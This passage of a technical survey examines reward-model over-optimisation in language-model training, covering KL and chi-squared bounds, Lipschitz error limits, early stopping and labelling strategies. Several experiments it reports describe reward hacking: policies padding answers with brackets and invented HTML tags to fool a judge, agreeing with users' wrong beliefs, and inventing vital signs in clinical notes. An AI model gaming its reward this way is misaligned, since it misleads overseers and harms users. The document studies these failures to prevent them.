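With L = 3 and σ = 0.1, the average error can rise by at most 0.42 at 1 nat and 1.34 at 10 nats. If no two replies are further apart than D, σ = D/2 always works.

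Some error functions reach this bound exactly. Suppose the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the error is linear with slope L. Moving the mean a distance s in the direction of steepest increase gives a KL divergence of s²/(2σ²) nats and raises the average error by L·s, which equals the bound. This result does not depend on the dimension, whereas the number of labels needed to cover a region grows exponentially with dimension.

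The guarantee that avoids that growth is weaker, because it limits the average error but not the error of any one reply. L must also hold for every reply either policy might write, since probability may shift to replies far from the data. The developer still has to measure the average error under the reference policy, but can do so with ordinary held-out labels.

#### What light tails require

The argument also works without a Lipschitz constant if the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) credits Mroueh and Nitsure with a bound of this kind on the reward gained from training.

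However, the sub-Gaussian constant can be far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates one reply in a million by 1 unit. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.001, but the smallest valid sub-Gaussian constant is 0.19. A developer who used 0.001 in the formula would conclude that a policy shift of 1 nat can raise the average error by at most 0.0014, when the true maximum is 0.095.

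Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an exact formula for the policy that maximises average score minus λ times the KL divergence. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Moving from the reference policy to this one changes the average of any quantity measured on replies, including the error, by that quantity's covariance with the rescaled factor exp(r̂/λ) under the reference policy. The average error therefore rises exactly when overrating is positively correlated with this factor, which grows exponentially with the score.

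An experimenter who knows the error can estimate the covariance from the reference policy's replies before any training. The estimate converges as the sample grows, but it can be badly wrong at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the flaw overrates one reply in a million by 10 units, all other replies score 0, and λ = 0.5. The optimal policy produces the overrated reply 99.8 per cent of the time. A sample of 1,000 replies misses it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the estimated change in error is then zero.

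Training may not reach the optimum. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest score possible at a given divergence, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

#### Heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if large errors are too common under the reference policy. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1. Replies with errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸ and an average error of 1.5 million. A policy that writes such replies one time in a thousand, and otherwise imitates the reference policy, has an average error of about 1,500. Its KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or about 0.04 nats. By raising the threshold and making such replies rarer, we can make the average error as large as we like while keeping the divergence arbitrarily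 close to zero.

If the true reward is bounded, its average hardly changes, because 99.9 per cent of the replies are the same as before. The policy gets an enormous score for no real improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in a 2024 paper and argue that a KL penalty does not mitigate it.

When the reward model's scores and the true reward are both bounded, errors can't be this large. The error then has light tails, but its sub-Gaussian constant may still be as large as half its range.

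### Limiting how much any reply can gain

A KL limit is weak against rare replies because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge factor costs only the logarithm of that factor. The chi-squared divergence charges much more for it. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

χ² = average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over replies from π₀.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error changes by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. This bound uses the ordinary standard deviation, so the tails need only be light enough to make it finite. In the heavy-tailed example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a limit of χ² = 10 keeps the change in average error below 2.8.

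The same inequality bounds the probability outside a trusted set by q + √(q·χ²). If q is one in a million and χ² = 100, this bound is about 1 per cent.

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one therefore gives more protection but also holds back real improvements. Raising the probability of a good reply from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent produces a KL divergence of 2.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 250. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 100 would cap that reply's probability at about 32 per cent.

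A KL penalty can also limit the ratio π/π₀ if the scores are bounded. When all scores for a prompt lie within an interval of width S, the optimal penalised policy multiplies each reply's probability by at most exp(S/λ). For S = 4 and λ = 0.5, this factor is about 3,000, so a set of replies with probability one in a million under π₀ has probability at most 0.3 per cent under the optimal policy. At λ = 0.25 the factor is 8.9 million, so the bound for the same set exceeds 1 and no longer constrains its probability.

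Some theories assume a limit on the ratio π/π₀. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes that a finite constant bounds this ratio for every policy within a given average KL divergence of the reference. This is weaker than assuming a bound for every possible policy, but the constant can be enormous. If a reply has reference probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a policy can produce it 0.4 per cent of the time with a KL divergence of less than 1 nat, which makes the ratio 4 × 10⁹⁷.

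### Low training error without low regret

Fluri and colleagues ask when a low average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. In an online summary of the theorems, the paper's first author (Lukas, 2025) calls a data distribution safe, for a chosen error limit and regret limit, if every reward model within the error limit leads to an optimal policy within the regret limit. Errors are fractions of the true reward's range, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

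Their guarantee of low regret requires data that give every possible input some probability, and how low the error must be depends on the rarest input. For a single prompt with one reply, the paper's sufficient condition reduces to

average error < (probability of the rarest reply) × (regret limit)/√2.

If the rarest reply has probability 10⁻⁶ and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below 7 × 10⁻⁸. Fluri and colleagues prove that their condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

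A reward model that meets a fixed limit on average error can still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and some bad policy writes only replies that make up 0.5 per cent of the data. A reward model can rank those replies highest and be exact on everything else. Its average error is then only about 0.005, which is within the limit, but the bad policy is optimal under it. Lukas gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers would be rare in training data, so a reward model could rate them highly with almost no effect on its measured error.

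Collecting different data may not help. If there are 100 bad policies and no two of them ever produce the same reply, then however the developer distributes the data, at least one policy's replies make up no more than 1 per cent of it. Every data distribution is then unsafe at an error limit of 0.01.

The result extends to training with a KL penalty. The theorem covers data drawn from a reference policy that gives every reply some probability. These data are unsafe if every prompt has a reply with low true reward and a sufficiently small probability under that policy.

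A simple case shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose every reply has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, except one bad reply with true reward −1 and reference probability q. The optimal penalised policy writes the bad reply half the time if that reply's score is λ·log(1/q). With λ = 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, the score is 13.8, which adds only 0.000015 to the average error. At q = 10⁻¹², the score is 27.6, but it adds only 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The overrating needed grows with the logarithm of 1/q, while its weight in the average shrinks in proportion to q.

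These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward model exists, but not that training would produce it. Lukas leaves open how much of the failure seen in practice comes from this source.

The proofs also allow the error to change as sharply as necessary, and a Lipschitz bound on the error would rule out some of these reward models. In the last example, suppose the error has Lipschitz constant L = 3 and a correctly scored reply lies at distance 0.1 from the bad one. The model can then overrate the bad reply by at most 0.3, so it scores that reply at −0.7 or lower. This protection depends on having a label nearby, and rare replies are the least likely to have one.

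### Stopping early at a known angle

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on the angle between two rewards, the score and the true reward. For a single prompt, we can write a policy as a vector of probabilities and a reward as a vector of values, each with one entry per reply. The policy's average reward is the dot product of the two vectors. Subtracting a constant from every value in a reward vector doesn't affect which policy is better, so Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of each reward that make no difference, then measure the angle θ between what remains of the two rewards.

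At the start of training the policy can move straight along the score vector. If θ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Later some probabilities reach zero and can't fall further, so the policy has to turn away from the score vector. If it now moves at an angle φ to the score, some true reward within θ of the score falls exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

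(gain in average score)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the score vector).

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once the score rises at less than half the fastest possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed, but its theorem is correct.) If the rate of gain falls steadily during training, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a decline in true reward.

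Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, random environments and trees, with 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. Early stopping prevented any such fall, but the policy lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The researchers could supply the correct angle because they had generated both rewards. If the assumed angle is too small, the stopping rule may give no protection.

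The rule can be very conservative when there are many possible replies. Suppose a prompt has a million replies, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and θ = 10 degrees. The score vector has length 1,000, so training stops when the rate falls below 174. If only k replies still have positive probability, the rate can't exceed √k times the standard deviation of their scores. If that standard deviation is at most 1, training stops by the time about 30,000 replies remain. A policy spread over that many replies may still be far from the best policy.

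Upper limits on θ and L are equally hard to establish. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but θ depends on errors at all replies, including those nobody has labelled.

### Labelling what an optimised policy might write

The theorems so far take the data as given. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which replies a developer should label to correct a reward model before optimising against it. Their first theorem bounds the regret relative to a policy trained on the true reward with the same KL penalty:

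regret ≤ C × (variance of the error)/(2λ).

The variance is measured on the corrected model's error over the distribution of labelled replies. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a reply's probability under an optimised policy to its probability under the labelling distribution. This maximum includes the policies optimised for the corrected score, for the true reward and for every mixture of the two.

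The proof uses the fact that the regret depends on the variance of the error under these optimised policies, which is at most C times the variance under the labelling distribution. If C = 1,000, λ = 0.5 and the error has standard deviation 0.01 under the labelling distribution, the regret is at most 0.1. A constant error has no variance, so the arbitrary offset in preference rewards adds no regret.

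The true reward is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every plausible candidate. For each reply, they take the highest probability that any policy optimised for one of these rewards would give it. Rescaling these maxima to sum to 1 gives a distribution called the envelope, which minimises the worst-case coverage factor. A labelling distribution with worst-case coverage factor C must give each reply at least its maximum divided by C. Since the labelling probabilities sum to 1, C is at least the sum of the maxima, and for the envelope it equals that sum.

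The set of plausible rewards is again an assumption. In the paper, it contains rewards close to the current model's score, with limits on the variance and range of the difference. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically can't be verified. It lets a developer sample from the envelope by drawing replies from a policy optimised against the uncorrected model and keeping the rarer ones more often.

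The theory includes a simple case with one good output and K equally rare bad ones, whose probabilities sum to ε. The model overrates every bad output. If K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, about 20,000 labels from the envelope are enough to correct all the bad outputs with 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary sampling probably still misses some after 1.8 million labels, and strong optimisation then finds them. This count applies if a label corrects only the output it belongs to. If the error had a known Lipschitz constant, one label would also limit the error at similar outputs, and clusters of bad outputs would need fewer labels.

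#### Two experiments

The first experiment trained a small language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. A second model scored the notes for completeness and tended to reward invented vital signs. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the true reward. Another model rewrote the scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, which came either from the original policy or from the envelope.

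| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels from the original policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage, but quality was hardly better than the untrained model's. The results are averages over three training runs, and no physician checked the notes.

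In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 per cent to 37.7 per cent. After 256 labels from the original model, the error rate was still above 33 per cent, while 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1 per cent. Each of the 58 questions had only two answers, so a developer could have labelled all 116. The experiment is therefore a clean test of the sampling theory, but it doesn't show how well the method finds rare errors among the vast number of replies a language model can write.

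### Losing good replies

A KL penalty also does little to preserve good replies. If the reference policy writes an optimal reply one time in six, a new policy that never does can have a KL divergence from it of log(6/5), or about 0.18 nats.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) that training can come close to this. By coverage they mean how likely a policy is to write optimal replies, not how well the data cover the policy. Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the average reward and is the basis of PPO and GRPO. They construct a one-prompt problem where the base model writes an optimal reply at least one time in six. During training, the probability of an optimal reply becomes exponentially small even though the average reward keeps rising. Progress then nearly stops, because the gradient depends on replies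 that the policy almost never writes.

This coverage collapse happens even with exact gradients and with any strength of KL penalty. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy cannot stop the collapse until most of the coverage has been lost. Because the collapse arises from optimising a given reward, it can occur even if the reward model is perfect. A policy whose score has stalled may therefore not have found the best replies.

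Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals. Each stage can then use a strong penalty and still make progress. If every stage is solved accurately enough, the policy converges to the highest reward, and for most prompts its probability of writing an optimal reply stays at least half the base model's throughout training.

With an imperfect reward model, this remedy weakens the protection against over-optimisation. If each stage is solved exactly with penalty weight λ, the policy's probabilities after t stages are the base model's multiplied by exp(t·r̂/λ) and rescaled. A single stage with penalty weight λ/t gives the same policy, so twenty stages at λ = 1 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.05. In the earlier example, where scores lie in a range of 4, this raises the limit on how much any reply's probability can grow from a factor of 55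 to about 10³⁵. TRPO also measures divergence from the latest policy, so it limits each update but not the total distance from the policy that generated the labelled replies.

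## Experiments on smoothness, distance from data and reward hacking

The guarantees so far depend on constants that a developer usually can't verify. Several groups have tested a weaker claim, that smoother scores, or policies that stay near the data, are associated with less over-optimisation in practice. They mostly study this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. "Smoothness" means something different in nearly every experiment, and none of them reports the Lipschitz constant of the error function.

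### Sharp scores and image quality

Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, to maximise the score of HPSv2, a reward model for images. Throughout training they tracked the sharpness of HPSv2, the average drop in score when each image changes by a small amount ρ in the worst direction. They approximated the worst direction with a single step against the gradient:

r̂(x) − r̂(x − ρ∇r̂(x)/‖∇r̂(x)‖).

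For small ρ, this is about ρ times the gradient norm, so the sharpness measures an average slope in image space at the images the generator produces.

Image quality was lower when sharpness was higher. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, two other reward models used as proxies for human preference. A straight-line fit on sharpness would explain about 64 per cent of the variation in PickScore and 45 per cent in ImageReward.

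These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the measurements come from successive stages of training. Any quantity that rises steadily during training correlates negatively with any quantity that falls steadily. For example, if quality is 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3 at five successive checkpoints, its correlation with the checkpoint number is −0.98. Kim and Sim also chose the single-step formula because it correlated best with quality, which tends to inflate the reported correlation.

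Their intervention is more informative. They replaced each image's score with the approximate lowest score nearby and perturbed the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score. The table shows the effect on AlignProp, which passes the reward's gradient back through the image generator.

| | HPSv2.1 (a version of the training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
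| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with both perturbations | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Plain AlignProp raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a mild case of reward hacking. With the perturbations, all three scores rose. But the training reward rose by another seven points, so the perturbations may simply have made the optimiser more effective, which would also produce better images. Another method, ReFL, already improved all three scores without the perturbations, and adding them raised PickScore by only 0.17.

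All three scores come from reward models, which may share errors. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they say this study was too small to be conclusive.

### Flatness in the policy's weights

Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared norm of the policy gradient, which is the rate at which the expected score changes with the policy's weights. To do this with little compute, they shift the weights slightly along the gradient and calculate the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the shift, shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller.

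They tested this gradient regularisation on Qwen2.5 language models. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences that trained the reward model and also judged the final replies. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Its reward came either from a program that checks the answer or from a small language model judge. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

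| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | GSM8K with program, 0.5B | GSM8K with program, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
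| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Reward hacking is clearest in the runs with a judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5, but without a penalty the 1.5B policy's accuracy still fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the 0.5B runs, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Because a program can check the final answers, the researchers could measure the true reward directly, without a gold model.

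The last two columns don't fully fit this explanation. The program's reward was a correct check plus a bonus for the right format, so there was little error to exploit, yet gradient regularisation still raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the policy focusing less on the easy format bonus. But they found a similar gain on MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy rose to 57.6 per cent with regularisation and 54.8 per cent without. On the hardest fifth of those questions, the unregularised policy's accuracy fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent after step 250, while the regularised policy's rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from better training, whether or not the reward has errors.

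The GSM8K results also do not confirm the theory behind the method. The theory assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing reward could violate this assumption.

The gradient norm can also be small because the policy has become nearly certain of its choice. Suppose a policy chooses between two replies with scores 0 and 1, and writes the better one with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is its only weight. The gradient of the expected score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, although the gap between the two scores is still 1.

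#### Resetting the reference policy

With exact optimisation, repeatedly resetting the reference policy is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues found that this equivalence didn't hold in real training. In a summarisation task with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, no single penalty strength matched the results of resetting. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for Pythia 1B and from 54.1 to 70.2 for Qwen 0.5B, but made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B (82.5 against 82.0).

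After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own replies fell with it. Because this happened after every reset, a steady trend over training can't easily explain it. The evidence is still only a correlation between the gradient norm and the average loss, rather than the worst error.

### A Lipschitz penalty in imitation learning

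An older line of work penalises the slope of the reward itself. In imitation learning, an agent has to copy an expert without seeing a reward. One approach trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for looking like the expert. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, added to the discriminator's loss a multiple of the average of

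(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²,

where D is the discriminator's output, s is the robot's state, a is its action and k is the target slope. Smoothness here concerns the inputs of the reward, as it does in the error bound.

The experiments tested the gradient penalty on simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task. Without it, the agent earned almost no reward. Limiting the norms of the discriminator's weight matrices and smoothing its labels, two other common remedies, helped but left the agent far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to the expert. The easiest task was the only one where the penalty made little difference. A version that penalises only slopes above k did about as well, so an upper limit on the slope was enough.

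The reason lies in how the agent learns. It uses old data (off-policy learning) and trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward partly from the critic's own predictions. A narrow peak in the reward then becomes a peak in the critic, which the policy climbs. Slopes can also accumulate over time. Suppose two trajectories start a distance D apart, each step multiplies their distance by at most c, and a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L, the trajectories' total rewards differ by at most

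L·D·(1 + γc + (γc)² + …).

With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the sum in brackets is 100. With c = 1.02 it diverges, so a smooth reward no longer guarantees a smooth critic.

When the agent learned from fresh data (on-policy learning), it did well without the penalty. It reached its best performance sooner without the penalty on two of the five tasks, but the penalty helped on the other three, including the most complex. Blondé and colleagues discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often worked as well as the penalty. They reply that these regularisers limit slopes indirectly. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to attribute the benefit to the Lipschitz constraint in particular.

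Ackermann and colleagues train language models on fresh replies and without a critic, so their setup is closer to the case where the penalty was optional. The imitation reward also keeps changing as the agent improves, whereas developers usually freeze a reward model before optimising against it. The penalty covers only sampled inputs, so it can't certify a Lipschitz constant.

### Different scores for equally good answers

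*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. For example, the question "Who won at Wimbledon in 2019?" has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah", who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It gave a player who had won nothing that year −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

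Oversensitivity is directly relevant to the error function, although it doesn't involve a distance between answers. When two answers have equal true rewards, the difference between their scores equals the difference between their errors, so the change in error can be measured without estimating how much better one answer is.

Tests that measure only how often the model scores the better answer higher can't detect the problem. Suppose each step in true quality raises the score by s, and irrelevant features add an amount spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. A better answer always scores higher than a worse one, so the model's test accuracy is perfect. Yet two equally good answers score within s/10 of each other only 19 per cent of the time.

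Real reward models show the same pattern on a benchmark of questions with several correct answers. The table also shows the effect of clustering, a remedy. Viswanathan and colleagues score each answer four times with randomly chosen units of the network switched off, and use the spread of the four scores to judge which score differences are negligible. They then group answers with similar scores and replace each score with the rank of its group.

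| Reward model | Better answer clearly ahead, original | Better answer clearly ahead, clustered | Equally good answers treated as tied, original | Equally good answers treated as tied, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Scores count as tied if they differ by at most a tenth of a normalised scale. Averaging the four passes without clustering did not help, which suggests that the model's scores differ in consistent ways that a policy could learn to exploit.

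To test this, the researchers trained a reward model mostly on examples of following instructions, but 20 per cent of the pairs favoured hedged language. A policy optimised against the model's scores began to fill its answers with "possibly" and eventually followed instructions less well. Clustering curbed the hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the four real reward models. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. With only three runs per setting, that test can miss large losses. For Skywork V2 with the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent after clustering, but this doesn't count as a significant loss because one failed run pushed the standard deviation up to 28.3 points.

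Clustering makes the score less smooth, because the score jumps from one group to the next. It can still reduce the error by flattening the score among equally good answers. A smooth score would be worse wherever the true reward jumps.

### Stretched features and a constant that stays the same

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the weights and features of reward models with a linear head. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap between the preferred and the rejected reply grows. Training can widen this gap by lengthening the head's weight vector w or by moving the two replies' features apart. In their experiments, the length of w stayed close to 1, while the distance between the features grew and became more variable.

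The head's Lipschitz constant, which is the length of w, therefore stayed near 1 throughout. If training stretches all feature distances tenfold, every score gap grows tenfold, and a ball of fixed radius in feature space covers far fewer replies. The head's constant doesn't change, so a developer who monitored only that constant would miss the stretching.

Hong and colleagues argue that the growing spread in the lengths of the feature vectors is the main source of over-optimisation. By this they mean that a reward model's accuracy improves on familiar data but stalls or falls on new prompts, or on replies from new language models. This failure to generalise can occur even when no policy is optimising the reward.

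One proposed remedy adds the squared average score of each training batch to the loss. It reduced feature spread, and in a larger test the policy's replies became 40 per cent shorter while its win rate on a standard benchmark rose by 7 per cent. The remedy doesn't limit the slope, because a pair with scores 100 and −100 averages zero and incurs no penalty. Since the penalty may also help in other ways, the improvement doesn't prove that feature spread was the cause.

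### Replies outside the training data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested whether reward models become less accurate away from their training data. They modeled the probability of each next token in that data and counted a reply as supported only if every token in it had positive probability given the text before it.

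A gold model ranked pairs of replies, each with one reply written during reinforcement learning and one from the initial policy. The reward model's ranking matched the gold model's on 75.91 per cent of pairs with supported replies and 58.10 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Unsupported replies became more common as training went on.

The comparison is hard to interpret because replies from late in training are more often unsupported but also come after more optimisation, which favours replies that the reward model overrates. Accuracy could therefore drop by the same amount even if support made no difference. Comparing supported and unsupported replies from the same stage of training would better separate the two explanations.

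Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. They prove that repeated improvement then leads to the best of the supported policies. A KL penalty, by contrast, also restrains the policy from moving to replies that the data cover well. In the SignCert-PO comparison, Dai and colleagues' method beat plain training in four of six settings and did clearly worse in the other two.

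Support differs from distance. "This medicine is not safe with alcohol" and the same sentence without "not" may both be supported, although only one is good advice. An unusual but correct word could make an excellent reply unsupported. Long replies are especially likely to be unsupported. If each token independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsupported, a 200-token reply has an 18 per cent chance.

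#### Uncertainty from the last layer

AdvPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer embeddings. For a linear head, a standard measure of this kind is

u(z) = √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled replies' features zᵢ, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Uncertainty is low in directions where the data vary a lot and high in directions where they hardly vary.

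This uncertainty also differs from distance to the nearest data point. Suppose 10,000 labelled replies have features at 1 or −1 along one axis, and λ = 1. A reply at 10 on that axis is 9 away from the nearest labelled reply, but its uncertainty is only 0.1. A reply at 1 on an axis where every labelled reply is at 0 has uncertainty 1. The first reply's uncertainty is low because the formula assumes that the true reward is linear in the features. If the true reward levels off or falls beyond the data, as with answer length, the error can be large even where the uncertainty is low.

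### Agreement far from the data

A developer can use any uncertainty estimate to make best-of-n sampling pessimistic, by subtracting a multiple of each reply's uncertainty from its score and keeping the reply with the highest result. With a multiple of 1, a reply with score 5 and uncertainty 3 ranks below one with score 4 and uncertainty 0.5. This helps only if uncertainty is higher for replies that the reward model overrates.

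*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found higher ensemble uncertainty for policies closer to the reward model's data, contrary to the assumption that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Separately trained reward models disagreed more about these policies' replies, so a penalty on disagreement would have pushed the optimiser away from the data.

The toy example of answer length shows how reward models can agree on a wrong score. Suppose two models have fitted different noise in the labels, so near the data they score a 100-word answer at 0.8 and 1.2 when its true reward is 1. Both have also learned that longer is better, so far from the data they both give a 300-word answer a score of 3 when its true reward is −1. Their disagreement falls from 0.4 to zero while the error of each rises from 0.2 to 4. Dai and colleagues also warn that all members of an ensemble may make the same mistake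 outside the data. In the SignCert-PO comparison, the method that penalises disagreement did worse than plain training in all four summarisation settings but better in both AlpacaFarm settings.

The result doesn't contradict the Lipschitz bound, which doesn't imply anything about where trained models will disagree. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses ensemble disagreement in place of distance. It also doesn't show whether the policies nearer the data had smaller errors. If they did, disagreement was a misleading signal; otherwise, closeness to the data was misleading too, perhaps because the labels there were noisy.

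### Searching for overrated replies

In adversarial training of reward models, researchers deliberately search for errors by training a language model to write poor replies that the reward model scores highly. They then add those replies to the reward model's training data. Such searches have generally found badly overrated replies even for reward models that do well on held-out comparisons. Retraining on these replies makes the reward model harder to exploit.

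As with slopes, though, a search gives only a lower bound on the largest error, and a search that finds no large errors may just have been too weak. Retraining also changes the error function, so earlier failed searches are little evidence that the new model's errors are small.

### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these experiments use another model in place of the true reward. Hong and colleagues use ArmoRM as their gold model. Viswanathan and colleagues found that ArmoRM was the worst of their four reward models at both recognising ties and ranking better answers higher. On the Wimbledon question, it scored one wrong answer above two correct ones. A policy can therefore raise its gold reward in such an experiment without giving better answers. The AlpacaFarm experiment has a related weakness, because a bias in GPT-4.1-Nano would affect both the training labels and the final evaluation.

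The GSM8K and robot experiments avoid this by checking the true reward directly. That is possible only because a program can compute the true reward, and developers need a learned reward least in such tasks.

The policies are also small. Ackermann and colleagues train language models of up to 3 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues one of 1.5 billion, and Viswanathan and colleagues one of 8 billion. A stronger policy may find errors that these can't.

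### The missing constant

A search of preprints found no published estimate of the Lipschitz constant of a language reward model's error function, though it may have missed one. The literature does contain arguments that a constant exists. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), for example, assumes Lipschitz reward models on the grounds that real data are finite, images have a bounded range and common training practices keep the weights bounded. Under these conditions, networks made of standard parts have a finite constant on that domain.

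The argument is sound but gives no number. The Lipschitz constant here is for a finite benchmark, so it doesn't cover replies outside that benchmark, and it applies to the reward model rather than to its error.

The Wimbledon example gives a rough lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of Skywork V1's error. "Novak Djokovic" and "Robert Farah" are equally correct, so the error changes by 18 units between them. Replacing one name with the other changes two words, so if distance is the number of replaced words, the constant is at least 9 per word. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it may not be typical, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover failures too. With L = 9, the bound would allow an error of 9 units one word away from a perfectly scored answer.
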